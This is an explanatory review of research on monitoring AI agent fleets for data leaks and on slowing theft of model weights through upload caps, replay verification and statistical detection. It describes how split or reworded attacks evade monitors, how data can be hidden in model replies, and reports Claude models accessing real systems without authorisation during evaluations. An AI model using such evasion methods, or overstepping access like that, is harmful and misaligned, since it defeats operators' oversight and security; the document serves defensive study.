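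Azarafrooz compared selective memory with reading everything. The test set has 54 invented scenarios, each a series of sessions with an agent in a particular role, such as customer support. Of these, 26 are attacks, 14 are ordinary work, and 14 are harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

Three monitors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each scenario. The first read each session separately and raised an alarm if any session broke the rules of the agent's role. The second read the full log of users' messages in order. The third read a memory with room for 50 messages.

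A language model first writes examples of messages that fit the agent's role. The system converts these to embeddings and measures their distances from their centre, adjusting for the directions in which they naturally vary. It stores a new message in this memory only if the message is farther from the centre than 90% of the examples. The monitor then reads the stored messages, starting with the most unusual. If the memory is full, the system merges similar entries and keeps the text of the more unusual one.

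In the first set of scenarios, every attack included at least one session that looked suspicious on its own. For the second set, another Claude model reworded the suspicious sessions to look authorised while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses, but it did not succeed with all of them. Both sets used the same harmless scenarios, so each monitor has only one set of false alarms.

| Monitor reads | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
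|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window. Even with the full log, the model classified many attacks as routine work, including six in which one session was suspicious enough to set off the session-by-session monitor. Azarafrooz calls this dilution: a few odd messages among many ordinary ones do not change the model's overall judgment.

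#### Where the memory's advantage came from

Twelve of the attacks in the second set no longer contained any session that looked suspicious by itself. Cross-session monitors are meant to catch such attacks, and Azarafrooz's lists of missed scenarios show how each monitor did on these twelve.

| Monitor reads | The 12 attacks that no single session reveals | The other 14 |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 0 | 14 |
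| Full log | 5 | 8 |
| Selected messages | 6 | 13 |

On those 12 attacks, the memory was barely better than the full log. Each caught about half, and together they caught seven. The memory's lead comes almost entirely from the other 14 attacks, where it kept ordinary messages from hiding one suspicious session. A simpler method could also do this by reading each session separately, reading the full log, and raising an alarm if either reading looks suspicious. It would have caught 19 of the 26 attacks, the same number as the memory, but with at least as many false alarms as the session-by-session monitor, which flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios.

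The memory also never filled up, because it had 50 places and the attack scenarios contained only 22 to 40 messages. The experiment therefore tested a filter that removes unremarkable messages, but not what happens when the memory is full. In a fleet that receives 10,000 messages a day, a filter that lets through one harmless message in ten would admit 1,000 a day for the same 50 places. The 2025 study had 30 places for up to 400 prompts, so it is better evidence about a memory that has to discard some of its contents, and harmless prompts did cause problems there.

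The monitor with the memory had different instructions from the one with the full log, because its input was in a different form. Azarafrooz does not establish how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

The numbers are small, as the paper emphasises. In the second set, the monitor caught seven attacks with the memory but not with the full log, and one with the full log but not with the memory. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time. One author designed the scenarios, the memory and the scoring. Claude models did both the rewording and the judging, and nobody tried to improve their first-draft instructions. Models from another company might read the reworded sessions differently.

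The full log scores higher than the memory on both sets by the paper's own overall measure. Nearly a third of that score is for keeping the memory's order stable, which lowers running costs by letting the model reuse earlier computation. The full log automatically gets full marks for this because it has no memory to reorder, so the numbers of attacks caught and false alarms are a better basis for comparison.

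### Prompts or logs?

Azarafrooz argues that monitors should read the prompts that go into agents rather than the logs of what the agents did. One reason is that a log entry may come too late to stop a leak. A prompt such as "summarise this file and send the summary to this address" describes the leak before it happens, so a monitor can still prevent it.

The other part is mathematical. An attacker's goal G shapes the prompts P, the prompts shape what the agents do E, and the agents' actions produce the logs L. *Mutual information*, written I(G; P), measures how much knowing P reduces uncertainty about G. If each stage depends only on the one before it, information about the goal can be lost along the way but never gained:

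I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it is correct. The question is whether leaks follow that chain.

In some attacks, the attacker's goal never passes through a prompt. If the attacker compromises a serving machine, for example, I(G; P) is zero, though network records may still contain some trace of the theft. Instructions planted on a web page also bypass the user's prompt, but the argument still holds for them if the monitor reads everything that reaches the model, including the pages it fetches.

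A model may also do something that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation during security evaluations. A mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. A monitor could not have learned from a test's instructions that the connection was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

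Even when a prompt does start the leak, the operator may need to know what data left more than what the attacker wanted. Suppose 1,000 agents receive the same harmless prompt and one of them accidentally pastes a password into an outside request. The prompts contain no information about which agent did it, but the record of that tool call shows it directly. If D is the data that left, the prompts (P) affect D only through the agents' actions (E). The same inequality then gives I(D; P) ≤ I(D; E), so the record of actions is at least as informative about D as the prompts are.

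The inequality also doesn't show how well a monitor can use the information it receives. The selected messages came from the full log, so they can't contain more information about the attack than the log does. Yet the same model caught six more attacks when it read them instead of the full log. The paper's main result therefore shows that more information doesn't always improve detection.

An operator therefore needs both prompts, for a chance to stop a leak before it happens, and records of actions, to detect leaks that don't show up in any prompt.

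### What Anthropic has deployed

The 2025 Claude espionage campaign gave separate jobs to separate instances. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the campaign's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated.

Anthropic has described two systems that read across conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one that groups them by topic. A model summarises each conversation, the system groups the summaries by their embeddings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, although long agent transcripts would cost more to summarise.

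Clio found several networks of accounts that were breaking Anthropic's rules. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Another large group of accounts used the same complicated prompt structure. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a search for matching text would have missed several of these cases.

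This is the best evidence from real traffic that grouping conversations by meaning can expose coordination. Clio's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many networks it missed. Clio looks for patterns that many conversations share, so the researchers do not consider it useful for detecting a rare event, even a very serious one. It also excludes customers whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data, so a leak through their agents would not appear.

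Clio has two versions. The one for studying how people use Claude protects privacy by dropping any group with too few accounts or conversations, so it would also drop a leak from a few accounts. The one for safety investigations keeps small groups and lets a few authorised staff trace them to accounts. Staff review what it finds, and Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically because of a Clio group.

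The other system summarises in stages. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain how Anthropic used it to watch for misuse after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. A model summarises each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Another step combines hundreds of these summaries into a report that describes the overall pattern, rates how harmful it looks, and cites examples for a person to check. Hundreds of requests to click a button could be a scheme to defraud advertisers, for example, even if any one of them could be a website test.

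Staff compared the system's summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not mentioned such attempts. By February 2025, the worst real misuse it had found, excluding activity by known testers, was a small amount of advertising spam.

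These reports usually cover one user. Detecting a leak spread over a fleet depends heavily on which sessions are summarised together. If 40 of 10,000 sessions are leaking and each report covers 400 sessions chosen at random, a report contains fewer than two leaking sessions on average. Grouping sessions by account or destination first could bring the 40 together. Each session's summary would also have to include the relevant detail, and a model that reduces a long coding session to a few hundred tokens could easily leave out one slightly oversized request.

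Neither system stops a request in progress. Anthropic does that with classifiers, which can change or sometimes stop Claude's reply. It separately investigates accounts with a pattern of violations.

### Which leaks would these monitors catch?

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the two main experiments. The closest independent test is *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which staged attacks inside a simulated AI laboratory, including theft of a model's weights. A monitor flagged 3.4% of successful split attacks when it read each agent separately and 41% when it read the whole team together. It flagged 82% of attacks by a single agent. The researchers told the monitor which agents belonged together, so the 41% figure assumes the grouping is already known.

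They designed those attacks to get past monitoring of separate agents, so the 41% applies to unusually difficult cases. It is still similar to Azarafrooz's result, in which about half of the 12 hardest attacks were caught. Combining the pieces of an attack greatly improves detection, but a model given all of them often fails to connect them.

Four of Azarafrooz's scenarios are particularly close to data leaks. The table shows which monitors caught them in the second set.

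| Leak | One session at a time | Full log | Selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions find, summarise and send a file | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A session rewrites a secret as neutral text before another sends it | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Many harmless questions add up to sensitive information | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Several sessions collect credentials step by step | Missed | Caught | Caught |

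With one scenario of each kind, this is encouraging but weak evidence. Only the last of the four was invisible in every single session.

The monitor that groups requests by meaning has a different limitation, because it depends on the pieces resembling each other, as the parts of one hacking task often do. It should work well against distillation, where thousands of accounts send variations of the same request. It is less suited to the four-session credential leak, because listing files, summarising a configuration and sending a status report are different kinds of work. The embeddings of these requests may fall into separate groups unless the requests mention the same project or file.

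The coding fleet has the opposite problem. If all 10,000 agents work on the same repository, leaking and clean sessions look alike and fall into the same groups. An extra 10 KB in an outside request may barely change a session's suspicion score. Since the monitor adds up only the highest scores and requires several to be above a minimum, thousands of tiny increases have no effect.

An operator could pool those scores in the same way as uploads, but the same weaknesses would apply. For example, a change in the agents' instructions could shift every score at once. Pooling would also work only if the scoring model responds at least slightly to the leak. None of these studies tested pooling the scores.

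When a compromised machine hides data in a model's replies, a monitor's scores would probably not change, because the questions are ordinary, the answers read normally, and the transcripts contain no plan to find. A defender has to check instead whether the replies are what the model should have produced.

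## How far can leaks through a model's own replies be limited?

An attacker who controls a server can hide stolen data in the model's replies, which customers still have to receive. The operator can limit the total amount of data that leaves and check whether the replies are what the model should have written.

### Capping the total

Suppose a data centre sends all its traffic through one exit that carries at most 100 GB a day. Sending 1 TB of weights through it takes at least ten days, whether one server sends them all or 10,000 servers each send a small part. Encrypting the weights doesn't shorten this, because the cap applies to every byte. The cap doesn't grow with the fleet, unlike the amount that can leak unnoticed under the square-root law.

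The cap has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. If ten data centres each hold the weights and each has its own 100 GB cap, an attacker inside all ten can send a tenth of the weights from each and have the full set in a day.

The cap must also allow legitimate traffic. The coding fleet uploads 20 GB a day, so any workable cap would let through enough data to copy the 100 MB repository 200 times. Caps are more useful for protecting weights, which the IAPS think-tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls "uniquely defensible" because of their size.

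#### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt developed this idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He argued that the text a company's best model writes over its lifetime might be so small compared with its weights that a cap on uploads could make it impossible to steal the weights through the network.

Greenblatt expected the total output of a company's best model to exceed the size of its weights by at most a few orders of magnitude, based on how companies divide their spending. A common rule for efficient training uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). If a company expected a model to write vastly more text than it trained on, it would usually do better to spend more on training. The company can then compress the model's output to make it smaller.

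In his scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data centre behind the cap. A weaker model, whose loss the company could tolerate, runs both inside and outside. The inner data centre uses the weaker model's predictions to compress each reply, and the outer one makes the same predictions to restore it. Words that the weaker model predicted take almost no space, and the rest take more. Customers' prompts don't count against the cap because they travel inwards, and an agent's intermediate reasoning can often stay inside.

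Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. The table shows how much the result depends on compression. The uncompressed figure assumes two bytes per token.

| Data sent per token | Total sent | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, uncompressed | 1,600 TB | 16 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | The same size |
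| 0.1 bits | 10 TB | A tenth of the size |

An experiment in the post, using small models, got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits was unlikely without further steps, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. He gave a cap about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out theft through the network, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful defence. He added that a thief would have to tamper with a large share of the replies for a long time, which customers might notice.

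#### How much time does a cap buy?

Later estimates of traffic are less favourable. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's models produce about 1 TB of text a day, and that a leading model's weights are about the same size. A cap on outgoing data just large enough for that text would delay a thief by only one day.

The delay may be even shorter. Rinberg started from the trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. He assumed two bytes per token, counted half the tokens as replies, and multiplied by four to estimate OpenAI's total. Those inputs give 4 TB of replies a day rather than 1 TB, and a delay of six hours. A reader of the post estimated that each data centre produces 1–10 TB of replies a day and that the weights take up 1–10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed.

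These figures cover all of a company's models, while Greenblatt's argument concerned only the best one. But if every day or week a widely used model outputs text equal in size to its weights, its lifetime output will be far larger than its weights even after compression, so the cap will delay theft but not prevent it.

Compression can lengthen the delay. Rinberg and his co-authors used a small language model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, or 9% when they adjusted the model to the topic of each conversation. The operator could then set the cap about ten times lower and gain about ten days instead of one.

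They also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the protected data centre. The small model then solved 23–72% of the problems it had first got wrong on easier tests, but only 7–38% of those on harder tests. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for real use.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could also compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. That would cut a ten-day delay to between 2.5 and 15 hours.

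#### Limits in practice

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these controls preliminary and more experimental than the company's other security measures. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits, but expected to lower them over time until it became very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It reported that setting limits had an immediate benefit because it forced staff to find out how data was leaving its systems.

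The announcement doesn't show how tight the limits are now. Rinberg's 2026 post says that Anthropic has rolled them out, but its source is the same announcement. The security standard that Anthropic was meeting also excluded state-backed attackers who specifically target the company.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, a US research institute, defined in 2024. The standard puts model weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, and physically limits how fast data can leave them. Staff have to move anything too large for this limit on encrypted storage devices.

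The standard's *Prevent Exfiltration* control requires hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if every other defence fails. Each organisation is supposed to set its own rate, low enough that stealing a model of that size would take too long to be worthwhile. To save capacity, the organisation can remove a model's reasoning from its replies or combine results before they leave. The control explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and it calls for other measures where they aren't.

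The assumption is easiest to meet when a company uses a model mainly for its own research, the use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. Their network has no connection to the outside world, so it couldn't serve the public directly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that answers requests through hardware links that carry data in only one direction. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restricted connections and fixed software would make it impractical for most other uses.

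### Replaying the replies

With a cap, the operator assumes that every byte could be stolen data. If the operator could show that most replies contain no hidden data, a thief could smuggle out far less in the same amount of traffic. *Inference verification* does this by recomputing replies on a trusted machine.

It works because a language model's randomness is repeatable. The random numbers used to pick each token come from a *seed*, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A trusted machine with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If the server changed some tokens to carry a message, its output will differ from the trusted machine's.

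In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, a separate machine between the server and the customers logs every prompt, reply and seed. An isolated verification server then checks a random sample. Because each reply already exists, the verification server can process the whole text at once, rather than one token at a time, and check which token the seed would have produced at each position. For short texts, this typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the reply did.

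Sampling also works well against a leak split among many servers. If 1% of all replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 replies from the whole fleet has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. The required sample size is the same for ten servers as for 10,000. But one altered reply may look harmless, so the operator might want to catch at least 100, which takes a sample of 12,460 for the same 99% chance.

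#### Why honest servers disagree

Honest machines can produce different tokens from the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling at once. These differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied.

Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the replies as a tree that branches wherever two replies diverge. Only one token followed at about 95% of the points in the tree. The figure was 99.8% for a small Llama model that they ran on their own machine.

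An attacker can hide data in these disagreements. The researchers calculated the most data an attacker could send this way, whatever the method. A position where the verifier would accept any of A tokens can carry at most log₂ A bits, so one acceptable token allows no data and two allow at most one bit. In their experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of these had two, the limit would be 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the attacker could choose any token.

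The verifier scores each token by how likely an honest machine would be to pick it with that seed, and accepts tokens that score above a threshold. About 0.1% of honest tokens in one model's replies got the worst possible score, so the verifier sorts low-scoring tokens into two groups. It treats a token as "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices before the random numbers were applied, and as "dangerous" otherwise. If the cut-off is the top eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

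#### From one day to 200

The method was tested on four models, using 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, an attacker who avoided dangerous tokens could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to hide data.

Their example is a model with 1 TB of weights whose servers send out 1,000 GB a day. Without verification, an attacker who controlled all of that traffic could send out the weights in about one day. With verification, only 0.5% of the traffic, or 5 GB a day, can carry stolen data, so sending out the weights would take 200 days.

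The 200-day estimate applies only if the weights can't be compressed. If a thief first shrinks them 16-fold, the time falls to 12 or 13 days, and with 100-fold compression it falls to two. Capping the compressed size of replies wouldn't lengthen these times. If the operator compressed the day's replies from 1,000 GB to 100 GB, they would still contain the same number of tokens, with room for the same 5 GB of hidden data. The cap instead limits how much an attacker can send by bypassing the verifier.

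The paper is inconsistent about false positives. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the introduction gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The results section plots the rate for different thresholds but doesn't state which figure belongs to the 0.5% result. The rate applies to each token, so an honest reply of 500 tokens would contain five false flags on average at 1%, while only about one such reply in 20 would contain any at 0.01%. Even at the lower rate, a company sending 500 billion tokens a day would get 50 million false flags if it checked everything, so a single flag can't justify an alarm.

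#### What the check has to trust

The limit on hidden data holds only if the log contains what customers really received and the attacker can't choose the seeds or predict which replies the verifier will check. If the attacker could predict the checks, it could hide data in the other replies. If it could choose the seeds, the choice itself could carry a message while every reply passed the check. The limit doesn't cover messages hidden in the timing of replies.

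If an attacker can break into the main servers, the operator also needs a reason to think the verification server is safer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running simpler code on it, keeping it almost entirely offline, and letting out only its verdicts. It can be slow because customers don't wait for its results.

Replay checks the machine that runs the model, but not the model's behaviour. If a web page tricks an agent into sending out a password, an honest replay produces the same message, so the check passes. Replay also misses distillation, because every reply is genuine. It would also miss a model that deliberately revealed secrets in its normal replies.

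### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single reply looks wrong. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) add up the evidence over many replies with an *e-process*, a running score that the operator can check after every reply while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit. Keri Warr, of Anthropic, also worked on the verification paper.

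#### Calibration

The score requires a record of how often replies from honest servers differ from the replay. In the researchers' tests, between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one token that differed, depending on the model, so simply counting such replies would reveal little.

Where the differences occur is more informative. An honest server often picks the second-ranked token when the top two are nearly tied, but rounding errors rarely change the result when one is far ahead. The monitor therefore uses seven thresholds for the size of the lead and records, for each one, whether a reply contains a mismatch where the leading token was ahead by at least that much.

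The researchers used 125 honest replies to choose the levels and another 125 to measure how often each kind of mismatch occurs. With so few replies, a measured rate could be too low by chance, so they replaced each one with a cautious upper limit, q. The probability that any of the seven limits is too low is at most 0.5%.

This caution makes the monitor less sensitive. Even a mismatch that never occurred in 125 honest replies gets an upper limit of 5.6%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the operator would need about 7,200 honest replies without that mismatch.

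#### The update rule

Each of the seven levels has a score that starts at 1. After every reply, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contained that kind of mismatch and 0 if it didn't. The number λ controls how strongly the score reacts. The monitor sets it using earlier replies only. It is zero unless mismatches have been more common than q, and it rises with the excess up to a maximum of 0.5/q.

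Suppose q is 10% and an attack has raised the mismatch rate to 40%. Once the monitor has learned this rate, λ is about 3.3. A reply with a mismatch then multiplies the score by 4, and a reply without one multiplies it by ⅔. On an honest server with a 10% mismatch rate, the average factor would be 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1, so the score would not tend to grow. During the attack, the score grows by about 37% per reply and passes 200 after about 17 replies.

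The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. Ville's inequality guarantees that if a score starts at 1, never becomes negative and isn't expected to grow, its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most one in 200. Adding the 0.5% chance of a bad calibration brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The CUSUM scores described earlier don't have this guarantee, because each reset to zero creates another chance of a false alarm.

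#### Results on four models

The researchers simulated one attacker that knew the seed and one that didn't. The attacker that knew it could restrict its changes to near-ties, while the other's changes also fell in places where an honest server would rarely differ. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 replies.

When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. It raised no alarms on honest replies. For attackers who knew the seed, the table shows how often the monitor caught them within 250 replies, at three rates of leaking.

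| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two models send each token through only some of their parts. Small rounding errors may have larger effects in these models because they can change which parts a token goes through. The models' outputs differed from their replays more often, even where one token was much more likely than the others, which gave the attacker more room to hide data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to attribute this to the design.

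They also tested the rule from the verification paper by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This missed every attack by the attacker who didn't know the seed, and raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest sequences. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using the rule this way, and had left open how to combine flags over time.

The comparison does help estimate the uncertain false-positive rate. For the Llama model, 98.4% of honest sequences contained a dangerous token, which implies that about four of the 250 test replies contained one. If each of those replies had only one, dangerous tokens made up about 0.008% of the 52,000 tokens, close to the introduction's 0.01%. The other three models must have had more such replies, because all their honest sequences set off the alarm.

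#### Where the guarantee could fail

The 1% limit holds only if honest traffic continues to resemble the calibration replies. A software update or a customer who chooses prompts that produce many near-ties could change that. The calibration also has to be done while the server is known to be honest. In the experiments, the server handled one request at a time, so a server that handles several at once would need its own calibration.

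In the tests, each attack also began with the first reply. A later start would delay the alarm, because the monitor estimates the mismatch rate from all earlier replies. Suppose a server with a q of 10% has given 10,000 honest replies with a 5% mismatch rate, and an attack then raises the rate for new replies to 40%. The overall rate would not pass 10% for almost 1,700 replies, and until then the score wouldn't change. Restarting the monitor regularly would fix this, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at 1%, the operator would have to raise the alarm limit for later restarts.

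### Combining scores from many servers

If 10,000 servers each have their own monitor with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the operator should expect about 100 false alarms. The operator could raise each server's limit from 200 to 2 million to bring the chance of any false alarm back to about 1%. Because the scores grow by multiplication, the delay before an alarm increases much less than the limit does. In the example where a score grows by 37% per reply, the alarm would come after about 47 replies instead of 17.

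That works if one server leaks heavily. If the leak is spread thinly across many servers, each score may stay close to 1, and the operator has to combine the scores.

Averaging the servers' scores is always safe, because if no honest server's score is expected to grow, the average isn't either, even if the servers influence each other. Averaging catches a single server with a score above 2 million, since dividing by 10,000 leaves more than 200. But it doesn't add up weak evidence across servers. If all 10,000 servers have a score of 1.001, the average is also 1.001.

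Multiplying the scores does build up the evidence, because 10,000 scores of 1.001 multiply to about 22,000. However, this is valid only if each honest server's next score averages at most 1, given everything already observed from the other servers. Servers that vary independently meet this condition.

Suppose an honest server's score starts at 1, then either doubles or falls to zero with equal probability. If two servers' scores move independently, their product is 4 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, so it averages 1. If the same cause moves both, the product is 4 half of the time and averages 2. The product would then tend to grow even though both servers are honest, while the expected average of the two scores would still be 1.

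Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues follow the same principle within one server. They multiply the evidence from successive replies and average the seven scores because a single mismatch can affect several of them.

Multiplying the scores also works badly when only one server is leaking. If that server scores 10 million and the other 9,999 have each slipped to 0.998, the product is about 0.02, while the average is over 1,000. An operator who doesn't know how widely a leak is spread could calculate both and raise an alarm when the mean of the two reaches 200. This keeps the same guarantee if the servers are independent, and either result alone triggers the alarm if it reaches 400.

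Monitoring more servers can't make up for a cautious calibration. If 2 of 125 honest replies contain a mismatch, the measured rate is 1.6% but the upper limit is about 9%. A leak that raised the rate to 8% on every server would never build up a lasting score, because the monitor tests only for rates above the limit. With 12,500 honest replies and the same measured rate, the limit falls to about 2%. A large fleet can supply that many replies quickly, if the operator is sure its servers are honest at the time.

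### Small secrets still fit

These limits slow a leak, so they protect secrets that take a long time to send. The table shows how many tokens a thief would need at 0.02 bits per token. The times assume that the fleet writes 500 billion tokens a day, or 1,000 GB at two bytes per token, and that the thief can use all of them.

| Secret | Size in bits | Tokens needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 12,800 | A few thousandths of a second |
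| 100 MB code repository | 8 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | About 2 hours |
| 1 TB of weights | 8 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 800 days |

Leaking the weights takes 800 days here instead of 200 because 0.02 bits per token is a quarter of the 0.5% allowed in the earlier example.

Leaking the key takes only about 26 replies of 500 tokens each. If 256 servers each leaked one bit, each would need about 50 tokens, less than a paragraph. With the calibration that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used, one reply can multiply a server's score by at most 9.4, so a single altered reply could not bring any of those servers to the limit of 200. The researchers say that limiting leaks to the rates their monitor misses could slow the theft of weights but would not protect small secrets.

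Ideas are similarly hard to contain. RAND points out that insights into how to train better models can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen, whereas a company can keep weights on a few secured servers. An operator can prevent a key from leaking through replies by never storing it on a machine that answers customers, or limit the damage by replacing it often, so a stolen copy soon stops working.
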